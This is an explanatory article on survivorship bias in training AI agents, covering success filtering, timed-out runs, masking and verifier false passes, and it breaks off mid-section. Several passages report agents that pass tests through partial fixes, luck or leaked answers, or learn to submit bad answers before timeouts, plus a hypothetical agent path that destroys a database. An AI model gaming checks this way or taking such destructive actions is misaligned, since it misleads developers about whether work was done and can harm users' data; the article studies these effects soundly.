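# Survivorship bias from discarding failed and abandoned agent runs

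## What happens to agent runs that fail or never finish?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the result of each before taking the next. Developers train agents partly on records of earlier attempts, but they leave out many that ran out of time, crashed, ended when the user left, or produced a wrong result. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a selection while ignoring those that did not. A model that learns only from the attempts that were kept can make a similar error.

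A run is one attempt by an agent at one task (papers also say "trajectory" or "rollout"). *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of runs for training, represents a run as a sequence (u, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ), where u is the instruction and the rest are alternating actions and observations, ending with the last action aₙ. The agent then receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the task it completed.

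### From a request to a training example

*Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that supplies training systems with isolated machines, explains what happens when an agent is given a bug to fix. The task consists of a bug report, a code repository at a fixed version, and some tests. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the training software extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate, clean sandbox, and runs the tests there. The tests are the verifier, a general term for the test suite, program or judge model that decides whether a run succeeded. Verifiers make errors, including false passes, which are runs that the verifier accepts although the agent did not properly do the task.

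Developers next apply discard rules, meaning any rules that exclude a run, or its effect on the model, from training. The simplest is success filtering, which keeps only runs whose final result passes the verifier. A run that passes every rule is called a kept run, and developers can use it in two ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the actions in the run. Song and colleagues feed the whole run into the model but compute the training loss only on the agent's own words:

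L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | everything before tⱼ), summed over the tokens tⱼ that belong to the agent's actions.

Lowering L makes each of those actions more probable in the same situation, whether or not the action was good. The model therefore learns to copy the mistakes in a run along with everything else, so the choice of runs matters a lot.

Reinforcement learning can also use failed runs, because it makes actions from better-rewarded runs more likely and actions from worse-rewarded runs less likely. In the group-based version that *Sandman* describes, the agent attempts the same task several times. Each run's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight runs pass, each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

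Developers can also mask a run, which means leaving its actions out of the update so that training neither encourages nor discourages them. If they mask three of the six failures and also leave them out of the average, each pass now scores about +1.22 and each remaining failure about −0.82. Removing those runs therefore changes how strongly training encourages or discourages the actions in the remaining runs.

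### Four ways for a run to drop out

The software around the agent may end a run when it reaches a limit on time, turns or length. Such a run is censored, meaning that it was cut off before its result was known. Many pipelines never determine the result, so treating the run as a failure is a guess. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, covers trials in which the verifier graded whatever state the agent had left when time ran out. Of these graded timeouts, 11.8% passed, so a rule that drops every timeout also drops some successful runs.

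A crash or malformed output can also stop a run, and either the infrastructure or the agent can be the cause. An infrastructure fault is a failure of the machines or software around the agent, such as a sandbox that never starts. The agent can also cause the failure itself, by filling up the memory or writing a tool call too garbled to parse. In both cases the task-level result usually stays unknown. In the Terminal-Bench data, infrastructure errors accounted for roughly 27% of trials, and the analysis left them out. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, reports no exact way to separate the two causes when the agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment.

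Users can also abandon a run by closing the session or taking over the work. This happens only in real use, where there is often no test suite to check the result. The outcome of an abandoned run is unknown because people leave when an agent is hopeless, but also when a half-finished answer is already good enough.

The remaining case is the failed check, where the agent ends the run itself by submitting its work and the verifier rejects that work. Only in this case do the developers have a definite result, to the extent that they can trust the verifier.

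### Wald's missing aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias is a popular story from the Second World War. The American military wants to armour its bombers where returning planes have the most bullet holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to armour the engines, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts, and Wald's memoranda contain no advice about what the military should do. But the reasoning is authentic. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, later confirmed that the military leaned towards protecting the most-hit parts, and that Wald devised methods for estimating vulnerability that allowed for the planes that never returned.

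Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous printing of the wartime memoranda, works through an invented mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 untouched, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives any single hit. The planes that return with two hits are then a fraction q² of all the planes that took two hits, so dividing 29 by q² puts the lost ones back. The restored counts must add up to the 160 planes that took any hits at all:

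68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q = 0.85. Wald then estimated q for each part of the plane. The engines make up 26.9% of the exposed area, so they should take about 26.9% of the hits, but they have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. Scaling 0.85 by 0.193/0.269 gives 0.61, so a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time. The fuselage has 38.6% of the hits on returning planes, more than any other part, and a hit there brings the plane down only 5% of the time.

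Wald could not work out how dangerous a hit to each area was from the returning planes alone. He also needed the number of planes that set out and an outside estimate of where hits would land if no plane were lost. Without that estimate, the problem has no solution. If all the holes on the survivors are in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal, and the survivors would look the same in both cases. Similarly, in a set of only kept runs, a kind of task that the agent never attempted looks the same as one that it attempted a thousand times and always failed.

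### When missing runs mislead

Losing runs at random does little harm. If a power cut wipes out one run in ten, regardless of the task or how well the agent was doing, the developers have less data but the same mix of runs. The retention probability (the chance that a run of a given kind is used in training) is then equal for all kinds of run. Survivorship bias arises when this probability depends on how well the run was going, or on something correlated with that, such as the length of the task. Success filtering is the extreme case, with a retention probability of one for runs that pass and zero for runs that fail.

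Discarding interrupted runs can unintentionally leave long tasks underrepresented in the data, because a longer run is more likely to be interrupted, regardless of the quality of the agent's work. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), on the sandbox system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a computing cluster that routinely interrupts training jobs to make better use of the hardware. In earlier versions of the system, an interruption killed the agent's process, sometimes after substantial progress. DeepSeek has since moved that process onto separate machines so that a run can continue. If, for illustration, 2% of the runs still in progress were lost each hour, 98% of one-hour runs would finish, but only about 67% of twenty-hour runs would.

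The comparison with aircraft is limited because Wald was estimating a danger, which required accounting for the lost planes, while a developer is choosing examples for an agent to copy. Leaving out failures is deliberate and mostly sensible when the goal is a competent agent, but it may also remove something useful.

### Why developers discard runs

The simplest reason to discard failed runs is that a model trained to imitate them may copy their mistakes. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AgentTuning* by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model, once on filtered runs and once on unfiltered ones. The filtered version scored 1.96 against 1.34 on the kinds of task it had trained on, and 0.65 against 0.47 on unfamiliar kinds. This result applies only to failed runs used as examples to follow, and doesn't show whether they could help in some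 other form.

Developers also discard runs because broken environments produce false rewards. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance in agent training, points out that a failure in the environment can change what a training sample means, whereas a failure elsewhere might only delay it. If a database goes down just before the tests need it, a correct patch earns a reward of zero, and reinforcement learning pushes the model away from the actions that produced the patch. *SWE-Master* (2026) therefore masks every task whose container (the packaged environment for that task) fails to start. *ClawGym II* (2026) similarly discards runs that hit explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors. Both safeguards seem reasonable, provided that the environment really caused the failure.

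Long runs also tie up a training system's limited slots for runs in progress. In the *Sandman* setup, a run occupies a slot even while it waits for its sandbox. A stuck run can delay the collection of all the others, so systems like the one in *ClawGym II* cut runs off at a fixed time.

### How much goes missing

Zeng and colleagues used their filter to build AgentInstruct, an early and influential training set. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, attempt tasks in six environments (the cheaper GPT-3.5 did part of the work in one), and kept a run only if it earned the full reward. From 35,341 instructions they kept 1,866 runs, or 5.3%. Song and colleagues later wrote that more than 90% of the generated runs were discarded, and warned that this skews the data towards easy tasks, which they call "difficulty bias".

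Mind2Web, a collection of website-navigation tasks, accounts for much of that figure. It supplied 23,378 of the instructions but only 122 of the kept runs, even though Zeng and colleagues relaxed the rule there and accepted two-thirds of the full reward. Without Mind2Web, the share kept rises to about 15%. Of the six environments, ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, had the highest share, but even there it was only 35%. These numbers are from 2023 and a model far weaker than today's, so they are poor evidence of how much a current pipeline discards.

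Current pipelines do have more rules. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained a data-analysis agent on runs from a stronger "teacher" model, which worked under limits of 50 turns per run, 120 seconds per block of code and 400 seconds per task. Their filters then removed:

- runs with an invalid format, malformed tool calls or no submitted answer
- runs that skipped the steps the method requires for recording evidence
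- runs in which more than half of the code blocks failed
- runs shorter than 256 tokens or longer than about 32,000
- runs whose answers got a low score from a judge model

About 36,000 training examples remained. Many are single steps cut from longer runs, so this number cannot be used to calculate a discard rate.

Only the last filter on that list is success filtering. The length ceiling removes long runs even when their answers are right, and the code rule removes runs in which the agent struggled through most of its attempts before solving the problem. The losses also compound, so five rules that each keep 90% of the runs reaching them would together keep 59%.

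Jin and colleagues deliberately kept a small fraction of runs in which the agent makes a mistake and later repairs or works around it. When they cut runs into single steps, they dropped any step whose own code failed, but they left earlier errors in the context of the remaining steps so that the model trains on the correction but not the error.

They were stricter in the reinforcement learning stage, where they masked every run in which the agent failed to submit an answer within the turn limit or never made a successful tool call. This was meant to stop the model from imitating its own malformed runs early in training. One argument for masking is that their reward gives some credit for code that executes, so a run with no answer could still earn some reward. But the agent itself can cause these failures, unlike the container failures in *SWE-Master*. When an agent uses up all its turns without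 answering, masking the run means that training does not discourage the actions that led to that outcome.

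## Why do the surviving runs over-represent easy tasks and lucky paths?

Success filtering over-represents tasks that the agent usually solves and, within each task, the approaches that happened to pass. Both effects follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information.

Let w be a task's share of all attempts. The agent can approach the task by different paths, for example by reading a configuration file before editing it or by editing it straight away. Let π be the share of attempts at the task that follow a given path, and let Q be the chance that a run on that path passes the verifier. The task's success rate, s, is the average of Q over the attempts at it, and the overall pass rate, S, is the average of s over all attempts. After success filtering:

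task's share of all kept runs = w × s / S

path's share of the task's kept runs = π × Q / s

Discarding failed runs therefore increases a task's share of the data whenever the agent solves it more often than average, and increases a path's share of a task's runs whenever that path passes more often than the average attempt at the task. Neither formula includes how much a model could learn from a run.

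### The pull towards easy tasks

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks 1,000 times each, with success rates of 90%, 50% and 5%. A filter that keeps only successful runs leaves 900, 500 and 50. Each task made up a third of the attempts, but the easy one makes up 62% of the kept runs, the middle one 34% and the hard one 3%.

A developer can reduce the over-representation of easy tasks by limiting how many successes each task contributes. If the agent makes eight attempts at each task and the developer keeps at most one success, each task's average contribution equals its chance of succeeding at least once, 1 − (1 − s)⁸. That chance is above 99% for the easy and middle tasks and 34% for the hard one, so the shares become 43%, 43% and 14%. The limit also makes the dataset much smaller, cutting the average number of successes kept from the 24 attempts from 11.6 to 2.3.

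A cap does not help with a task the agent never solves, because there is no success to keep. Eight attempts at the 5% task all fail about two times in three, and the developer then cannot tell that task from an impossible one. Some never-solved tasks are impossible because the description is wrong or a test is broken, and dropping those does no harm.

There is some evidence that capping the number of successes kept per task helps. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), an agent made 30 attempts at each of a set of coding tasks, and training on at most two successes per task produced a slightly better agent than training on all of them. However, the cap favoured the successes with the fewest turns, so it changed more than the balance of tasks. In another experiment from the same paper, training on all 491 successes produced a better agent than training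 on one success from each of the 294 solved tasks, probably because there were more of them. Balancing the tasks seems to help, but the loss of data can outweigh the benefit.

*SWE-smith* (2025) keeps at most three runs per task to limit "easy data bias". *EvoCUA* (2026) intervenes earlier, shifting attempts from tasks the agent solves easily to borderline ones.

### How large is the bias in real datasets?

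In 2024, Song and colleagues tested for this bias on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product matching a description. They gave the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with no further training, 300 WebShop tasks that had survived the filter in AgentInstruct. It averaged 17.8 points out of 100, against 15.8 on the official test set. On 300 tasks from AgentBank, which also draws on human demonstrations and on runs with partial reward, the figures were 16.2 and 16.0. The tasks that survived AgentInstruct's stricter filter were therefore a little easier than the test tasks. However, the gap was only two points, and the model was a very weak agent by current standards.

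The model scored 62.4 points on the official test set after training on AgentInstruct's tasks and 62.8 after training on AgentBank's. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that difficulty bias may hurt the trained agent, but a 0.4-point difference is too small to support that.

Current pipelines still discard most of their runs. In *Marathoner* (2026), a project on very long tasks, the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Between 25% and 27% of the runs in each harness passed, leaving 40,820 kept runs. These cover at most 77% of the tasks, if no task passed in more than one harness, and at least about 27%, if the same tasks passed every time. Between 23% and 73% of the tasks therefore contributed no kept runs.

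The pool for *Marathoner* included 3,000 long tasks, which its developers built by chaining together 15,000 shorter ones, an average of five per long task. A run earns a reward only if it passes every test. If an agent solves each shorter task half the time, and the tasks are independent, it completes a chain of five about 3% of the time. Keeping only successful runs would then discard most runs on the tasks meant to teach the agent to work for longer.

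Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, measured how difficulty varies across mathematics problems for a model that writes out solutions without acting in an environment. Their 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. If it solved the rest half the time on average, the problems it almost always solved would make up about 66% of the correct solutions. To build their training sets, Deng and colleagues made 16 attempts at each problem and excluded any problem without a correct solution.

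That kind of exclusion makes sets of coding tasks measurably easier too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) compares training sets of 512 tasks, measuring difficulty by the model's success rate before training. Replacing the 77 never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solves raises the average success rate from just under 50% to 56.8%. Filtering out failed runs on the remaining tasks as well would tilt the set further toward easy ones.

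Hard tasks therefore make up a larger share of the discarded runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) notes that unresolved runs make up a large share of all runs on hard coding tasks, and *Terminal-World* (2026) suggests that failed runs are useful partly because they cover harder tasks.

A discard rule can change the range of tasks an agent solves even if the rule doesn't depend on whether runs succeeded. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports on agents trained on runs selected by likelihood, meaning how probable a model finds the actions in them. An agent trained on high-likelihood runs succeeded in 126 benchmark attempts across 26 tasks, while one trained on low-likelihood runs succeeded in 114 attempts across 30 tasks. The four-task difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect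 if familiar examples make an agent more consistent at what it can already do and unfamiliar ones widen its range.

### Every surviving guess is right

Success filtering also favors lucky paths within a task. Suppose an agent has to enter a port number in a configuration file. It can look the number up or guess it. A guess is right 60% of the time, and the tests fail whenever it is wrong. Keeping only successful runs removes the 40% of guesses that were wrong, so every guess in the training data is right.

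Filtering shifts the data towards looking the number up, but only gradually. Suppose the agent guesses in 800 of 1,000 runs and looks the number up in 200, and that 60% of the guesses and 95% of the look-ups pass. The filter keeps 480 guesses and 190 look-ups, so guessing falls from 80% of all runs to 72% of the kept runs. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept runs then trains the model to guess 72% of the time.

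The filter also cannot separate good steps from bad ones inside a run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Terminal-Bench scores only the final state of the environment, not the actions that led to it. Fine-tuning copies bad steps along with good ones, so *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues that a passing patch does not make up for the invented reasoning, redundant searches or pointless loops before it.

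### Why imitating successes still helps

None of this makes success filtering a bad idea. On a single task, a model that exactly imitates the kept runs succeeds at least as often as the agent that produced them. The proof is short. The imitating model takes each path with probability πQ/s, and the path then passes with probability Q. Summing πQ²/s over all paths gives

new success rate = E[Q²] / E[Q]

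where E[…] is the average over the original agent's choices. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so E[Q²] is at least E[Q]², and the new rate is at least E[Q], the old one. In the port example, the success rate rises from 67% to 69.9%.

Russo (2026) proves a version of this for tasks with many steps in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. At each step, the immediate relative gain equals the variance of Q divided by the square of its average. The gain is therefore large when the agent varies its choices and they strongly affect the result, and close to zero otherwise. Russo's example is a choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. An agent that picks them equally often succeeds 50% of the time, and imitating its successes raises this to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. Exact imitation cannot make the agent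 worse in this setting, though it may not help.

The guarantee depends on exact imitation, which real training does not achieve. Suppose a path is a complete sequence of actions and the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way. Every path then either always passes or always fails, so Q² equals Q and the formula gives a new success rate of 100%. A perfect imitator would therefore solve every training task that the original agent had ever solved. Trained models fall far short of this on new tasks because they have to generalise from a limited number of runs. Russo's analysis leaves out most of the effects of limited data and imperfect fitting.

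The skew towards easy tasks matters for the same reason. In a real model, 50 examples of a hard task and 900 examples of an easy one adjust the same parameters, so the model may learn the hard task less thoroughly. A perfect imitator would learn both equally well, even though the hard task makes up 3% of the kept runs and the easy one 62%.

### When luck misleads

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) constructs a case in which imitating good outcomes produces bad decisions, no matter how much data there is. An agent chooses among three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The third is a gamble that never gives a reward of exactly 1. The agent that collects the data picks each action a third of the time.

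Among the runs that received a reward of 1, two-thirds took the sure action and one-third gambled. The gamble's average reward is −2.5, so a model that imitates those runs averages (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17, although it could have received 1 every time by taking the sure action.

This is consistent with Russo's result. Imitation raises the rate at which the agent receives a reward of 1 from 50% to 83%, as E[Q²]/E[Q] predicts, which would be a large improvement if only that rate mattered. But some failures are worse than others, and discarding every failure also discards the evidence of how bad each one was.

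The same problem arises with coding agents when some of their failures do damage. For example, a reckless path might change a database without a backup, passing 95% of the time and destroying the data the other 5%. A careful path might pass 90% of the time and only time out when it fails. Success filtering slightly favours the reckless path and removes every run that destroyed the data.

A filter that is too strict can also select lucky runs. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions, of which 99 have volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably yields about 0.9. Keeping only runs above a moderately high reward picks out the reliable action, and works better than weighting runs in proportion to their rewards. With a higher threshold, the volatile actions dominate the remaining runs because they occasionally yield almost 1, and a model trained to imitate those runs performs worse than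 the original. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring runs takes the same risk if the scores are partly due to luck.

Paster and colleagues also prove that imitation reliably reproduces an outcome only if knowing the outcome would not change the odds of how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The port example violates this condition because knowing that a guessing run passed reveals that the guess was right. The problem can arise even if the environment isn't random. Each task has a fixed correct port, but the agent can't know it without looking, so across many similar tasks the same guess will be right on some and wrong on others.

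One test of the effect in games used a Decision Transformer, a model that receives a target score and predicts the actions that went with such scores in its training data. Giving it a high target score is much like filtering for high-scoring runs. It reached 0.80 out of a possible 1 in Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048. An alternative method, which labelled each run with the average result of similar runs to largely average out the luck, scored 0.99 and 0.81. The games are far simpler than agent work, but the results show that the problem occurs in trained models as well as in theory.

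### False passes gather on hard tasks

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts every run in which the agent did the task properly, and 2% of the runs in which the agent did not. The number of false passes then depends on the number of failed runs.

| True success rate | Genuine passes per 1,000 runs | False passes per 1,000 runs | False share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
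| 90% | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The few kept runs from hard tasks are therefore the least trustworthy in the set. The usual remedies for difficulty bias give these runs more weight, which can raise the share of false passes. If the developer keeps every pass from equal numbers of attempts at the 90%, 50% and 5% tasks, false passes make up about 2% of the data. Capping the data at one randomly chosen pass from eight attempts at each task raises that to almost 6%. Reweighting by difficulty would have a similar effect, so a developer who wants more hard examples also needs a better verifier.

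### How common are lucky passes?

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The runs came from eight models using the same agent software. For each task, the study merged several passing runs into a map of known ways to solve it. It then scored each remaining run on how well it matched the map and on whether it moved in a sensible order from exploring the code to changing it to checking the change.

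"Lucky Passes" accounted for 122 runs, or 10.7%. In these, the patch passed but the work behind it scored poorly. In 42 of them, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. Another 41 contained only a partial fix, which passed because the tests did not cover the rest. In 19, the agent made a small change and never checked it, and in 5 it wandered through the code for a very long time. The remaining 15 took an unusual but valid approach, so the label "lucky" hardly fits them.

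The 41 partial fixes are false passes and make up 3.6% of all passing runs. The rate of lucky passes varied between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of the time but had a lucky-pass rate of 18.7%, so a high pass rate does not guarantee careful work. Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63.1% of the lucky passes.

These figures have a survivorship problem too. Sahoo and colleagues left out tasks with fewer than five passing runs, which are the hardest tasks and the ones where false passes should be most common. Their map of good solutions also comes entirely from runs that passed, so if most of those runs share a bad habit, the method treats it as normal.

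The closest evidence on what happens when a model trains on lucky passes comes from *Meta-Task* (2026), since *AgentLens* does not measure this. *Meta-Task*, which studies agents that work in a command-line terminal, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,004 runs that had passed the tests, and separately on the 3,221 that a judge model also rated as good. The smaller set raised the average success rate by 3.3 percentage points. Many of the rejected runs took shortcuts, for instance because the task files gave away too much of the answer. However, the judge also removed very short runs, so some of the gain may have come from dropping easy examples.

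Stronger agents may make the problem worse. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether agents can trace a fault in a data system to its cause. An agent can sometimes name the right cause from the text of an error message without following the evidence. A filter that checks only the answer lets in more such runs as agents get stronger. *DataTrace* leaves open whether training on them harms a model.

### What happens over repeated rounds?

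Developers often repeat the cycle of having the agent attempt the tasks, filtering its runs and retraining it. If the task comes down to a single choice, each round multiplies a path's share by its chance of passing again, so after k rounds the share is proportional to π × Qᵏ. In the port example, look-ups rise from 20% of runs to 28% after one round, 71% after five and 96% after ten, so repeated filtering does eventually teach the agent to check.

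Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under ideal conditions, repeatedly training an agent on its successful runs converges on the best behaviour available among the actions the original agent already takes. The training can't add new actions, so an agent that never looks up the port number will still be guessing it after a thousand rounds.

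Each round starts from the same list of tasks, so the bias towards easy tasks grows only if the agent improves faster on them than on hard ones. If training raises the success rate from 90% to 98% on one task and from 50% to 80% on another, but leaves it at 5% on the hard task, the hard task's share of the kept runs falls from 3.4% to 2.7%.

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found a growing imbalance of this kind in mathematics. They had four models repeatedly generate solutions and train on the correct ones. Solutions to hard problems almost disappeared from the data, an effect known as tail narrowing, and the remaining solutions were shorter and more predictable than those in the original training set. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the models stopped improving after about the third.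 With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models did worse than they had after training on the original solutions alone.

To test whether the missing problems were responsible, Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for every problem that a model had failed to solve. Results improved at every number of attempts they tried. This is good evidence that the missing problems matter, but the reference solutions also contain knowledge the models lacked, so a better balance may not explain the whole gain.

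The starting difficulty also matters. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) reports experiments in which models began with success rates between 6% and 78% on different problem sets. Their test performance declined from round to round on very easy sets, and became unstable and sometimes collapsed on very hard ones. The paper's theory guarantees improvement only at moderate difficulty.

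*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* provides the clearest evidence that training a coding agent on its own successes can make it worse. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 491 successes by stronger models solved 15.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs. It then made six attempts at each training task and produced 868 successes of its own. The original model, retrained on both sets together, solved only 8.7%. With different agent software that restricted the model to a fixed workflow, two rounds of self-training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained less than one percentage point.

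Either an excess of easy tasks or sloppy habits in the weaker model's successful runs could explain the fall to 8.7%, and the experiment does not separate the two. These were 2024 models, and the developers thought a stronger starting model or a better training method might reverse the result.

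## What is lost when runs that hit a time or length limit are dropped?

Success filtering selects runs by their known results, but a censored run, one cut off by a time or length limit, often has no result. The agent may have been one command away from finishing, or it may have been repeating the same useless search. A run that times out after an hour shows only that the agent needed more than an hour, if it could do the task at all. Similarly, when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

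Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Thirty time out, and half of the other 70 succeed. Dropping the timeouts gives a success rate of 50%, but the agent succeeded within the limit in 35% of all runs. With unlimited time, the rate could be from 35% to 65%, depending on how many of the 30 would have succeeded.

Anyone who plans to use the agent under the same limit needs the 35% figure. The 50% figure would be a fair estimate of the success rate without a limit only if the timed-out runs would have succeeded as often as the others. That is unlikely, because agents tend to take longer on harder tasks.

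Dropping timeouts also distorts the results for some tasks far more than for others. Suppose 2% of runs at an easy task time out and 90% of the rest succeed, while 60% of runs at a hard task time out and half of the rest succeed. Dropping the timeouts raises the measured success rate from 88% to 90% on the easy task and from 20% to 50% on the hard one. The hard task also loses 60% of its runs, so the remaining data would over-represent the easy task even if the developers kept every failed run that finished.

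Studies of agent failure can have a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 (24%) ended abnormally or never completed. They attribute most of these to the infrastructure and the agent software, and leave them out.

### Four ways to treat a timed-out run

In reinforcement learning, developers can mask a timed-out run, score it as a failure, give it an extra penalty, or pause it and let the agent finish later. The first three can also change how training treats the other runs, by changing the group's average. The table extends the earlier example of eight runs with two passes by splitting the other six into three wrong answers and three timeouts. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a wrong answer.

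| Treatment of the timeouts | Each pass | Each wrong answer | Each timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as a failure (reward 0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask, and leave out of the average | +1.22 | −0.82 | no effect |
| Mask, but count as 0 in the average | +1.73 | −0.58 | no effect |
| Penalise (reward −1) | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |

Scoring a timeout as a failure discourages everything the agent did in that run, including any good work. Masking the run avoids this. A large timeout penalty also pulls the group's average score below that of a wrong answer, so training makes wrong answers more likely. The agent could learn to submit a bad answer before time runs out.

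Pausing a run that hits a limit is the only way to recover its missing result, but the developers have to store the run's state and wait for the score.

### How masking became common

*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced masking for over-length answers under the name "overlong filtering". The system trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. By default, training penalized any answer that exceeded the length limit, even when its reasoning was sound. Masking those answers instead raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

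The developers later added a penalty that grows with length, from zero at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. This raised the score from 38 to 41. The gradual penalty apparently helped in a way that masking had not, but the developers added their techniques one after another, and the gain from each may depend on the order.

The benefit of masking also depends on the limit. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which tested several such techniques on reasoning problems, found a substantial benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 20,000, masking mainly removed unproductive answers, and the model tended to write longer ones. This may be because a tight limit cuts off a lot of good work, while most answers that reach a loose limit are rambling.

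*DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent that Together AI built with the Agentica project, extended the technique to agents. Its "compact filtering" masks every run that reaches the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout.

The first concerns agents that pass by luck. An agent may fix a bug in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit unrelated files until it hits the limit. The tests still pass, so reinforcement learning would reward the aimless editing along with the fix. With compact filtering, an agent earns a reward only if it deliberately submits its work. This removes lucky passes that success filtering would have kept, but it also removes runs in which the agent had fixed the bug and was carefully checking the fix when time ran out.

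Together AI supports the first reason by comparing training curves for a 14-billion-parameter model with and without the filter. In these curves, filtering prevents or delays a collapse in reward. Its second reason is that filtering discourages excessive thinking at each step and encourages the agent to spread its reasoning over more steps. The evidence is a training run in which responses became shorter while the number of steps rose. The filter was on throughout that run, and there was no matching run without it, so another part of the training may have caused the change.

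The same project handled verifier timeouts differently. During training, the tests had five minutes to finish, compared with 30 minutes in the official benchmark. A patch whose tests took longer than five minutes earned zero, so a correct patch with slow tests counted as a failure.

Overlong filtering has since become part of large training recipes. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* documents the coding stages of its Nemotron 3 Super model, which have the filtering enabled. In the second stage, each run is limited to 200 turns, one hour and 196,608 tokens.

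### Masked runs that still count in the average

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains web research agents and only partly discards runs that hit a limit. Between 10% and 15% of its runs were "void", meaning that the agent hit the token or turn limit before giving a valid answer. Each void run receives a reward of −0.2, which counts towards its group's average, but the update excludes the run's actions. This is meant to stop truncated runs from destabilising training while still using them to judge the other runs.

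This can produce the same side effect as the large penalty in the table. *SynPlanResearch-R1* uses groups of 16 runs. If two are void and the other 14 all give completely wrong answers in the correct format, the average is slightly below zero and each wrong answer scores about +0.38. Training then makes all 14 wrong answers more likely and discourages nothing, because the two void runs are the only ones with negative scores and they are masked. Leaving the void runs out of the average seems better, since all 14 scores would then be zero and the group would have no effect.

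### When masking makes training worse

*SWE-Master* tested DeepSWE's rule on its own coding agent and got the opposite result. The reward fell continuously until training collapsed, whereas with the project's own reward design, the reward grew steadily and runs became longer. The *SWE-Master* developers suggest that the starting points explain the difference. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on agent runs, and used simpler tasks. The *SWE-Master* agent had already trained on long and varied runs. This explanation is plausible, but the projects differ in both prior training and task difficulty, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

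*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how masking runs that exceed the context limit can make looping more frequent. Those runs often involved an agent stuck in a loop, and masking them removes the penalty for looping. Masking runs that crash or produce malformed output likewise removes the penalty for those failures.

In the training run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, masking removed good work instead. A large fraction of the agent's attempts needed to be long and routinely hit the limit, so masking discarded most of each batch. The few attempts left in a group often had the same result, which gives each of them a score of zero. If every attempt has a 50% chance of passing, eight attempts will all have the same result less than 1% of the time, but two will half the time. The reward stopped improving, and the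 training loss didn't show why. The fix was to raise the length limit.

These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of masking depends on how often runs time out and what those runs contain. Masking would do little when timeouts are rare. It would help when the timed-out runs are a confusing mix of sound work and accidental success, and hurt when they are mostly loops that training should discourage or good runs that it should use. A developer would have to read a sample of the timed-out runs to know which case applies, and the answer could change during training.

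Several systems handle long runs more selectively:

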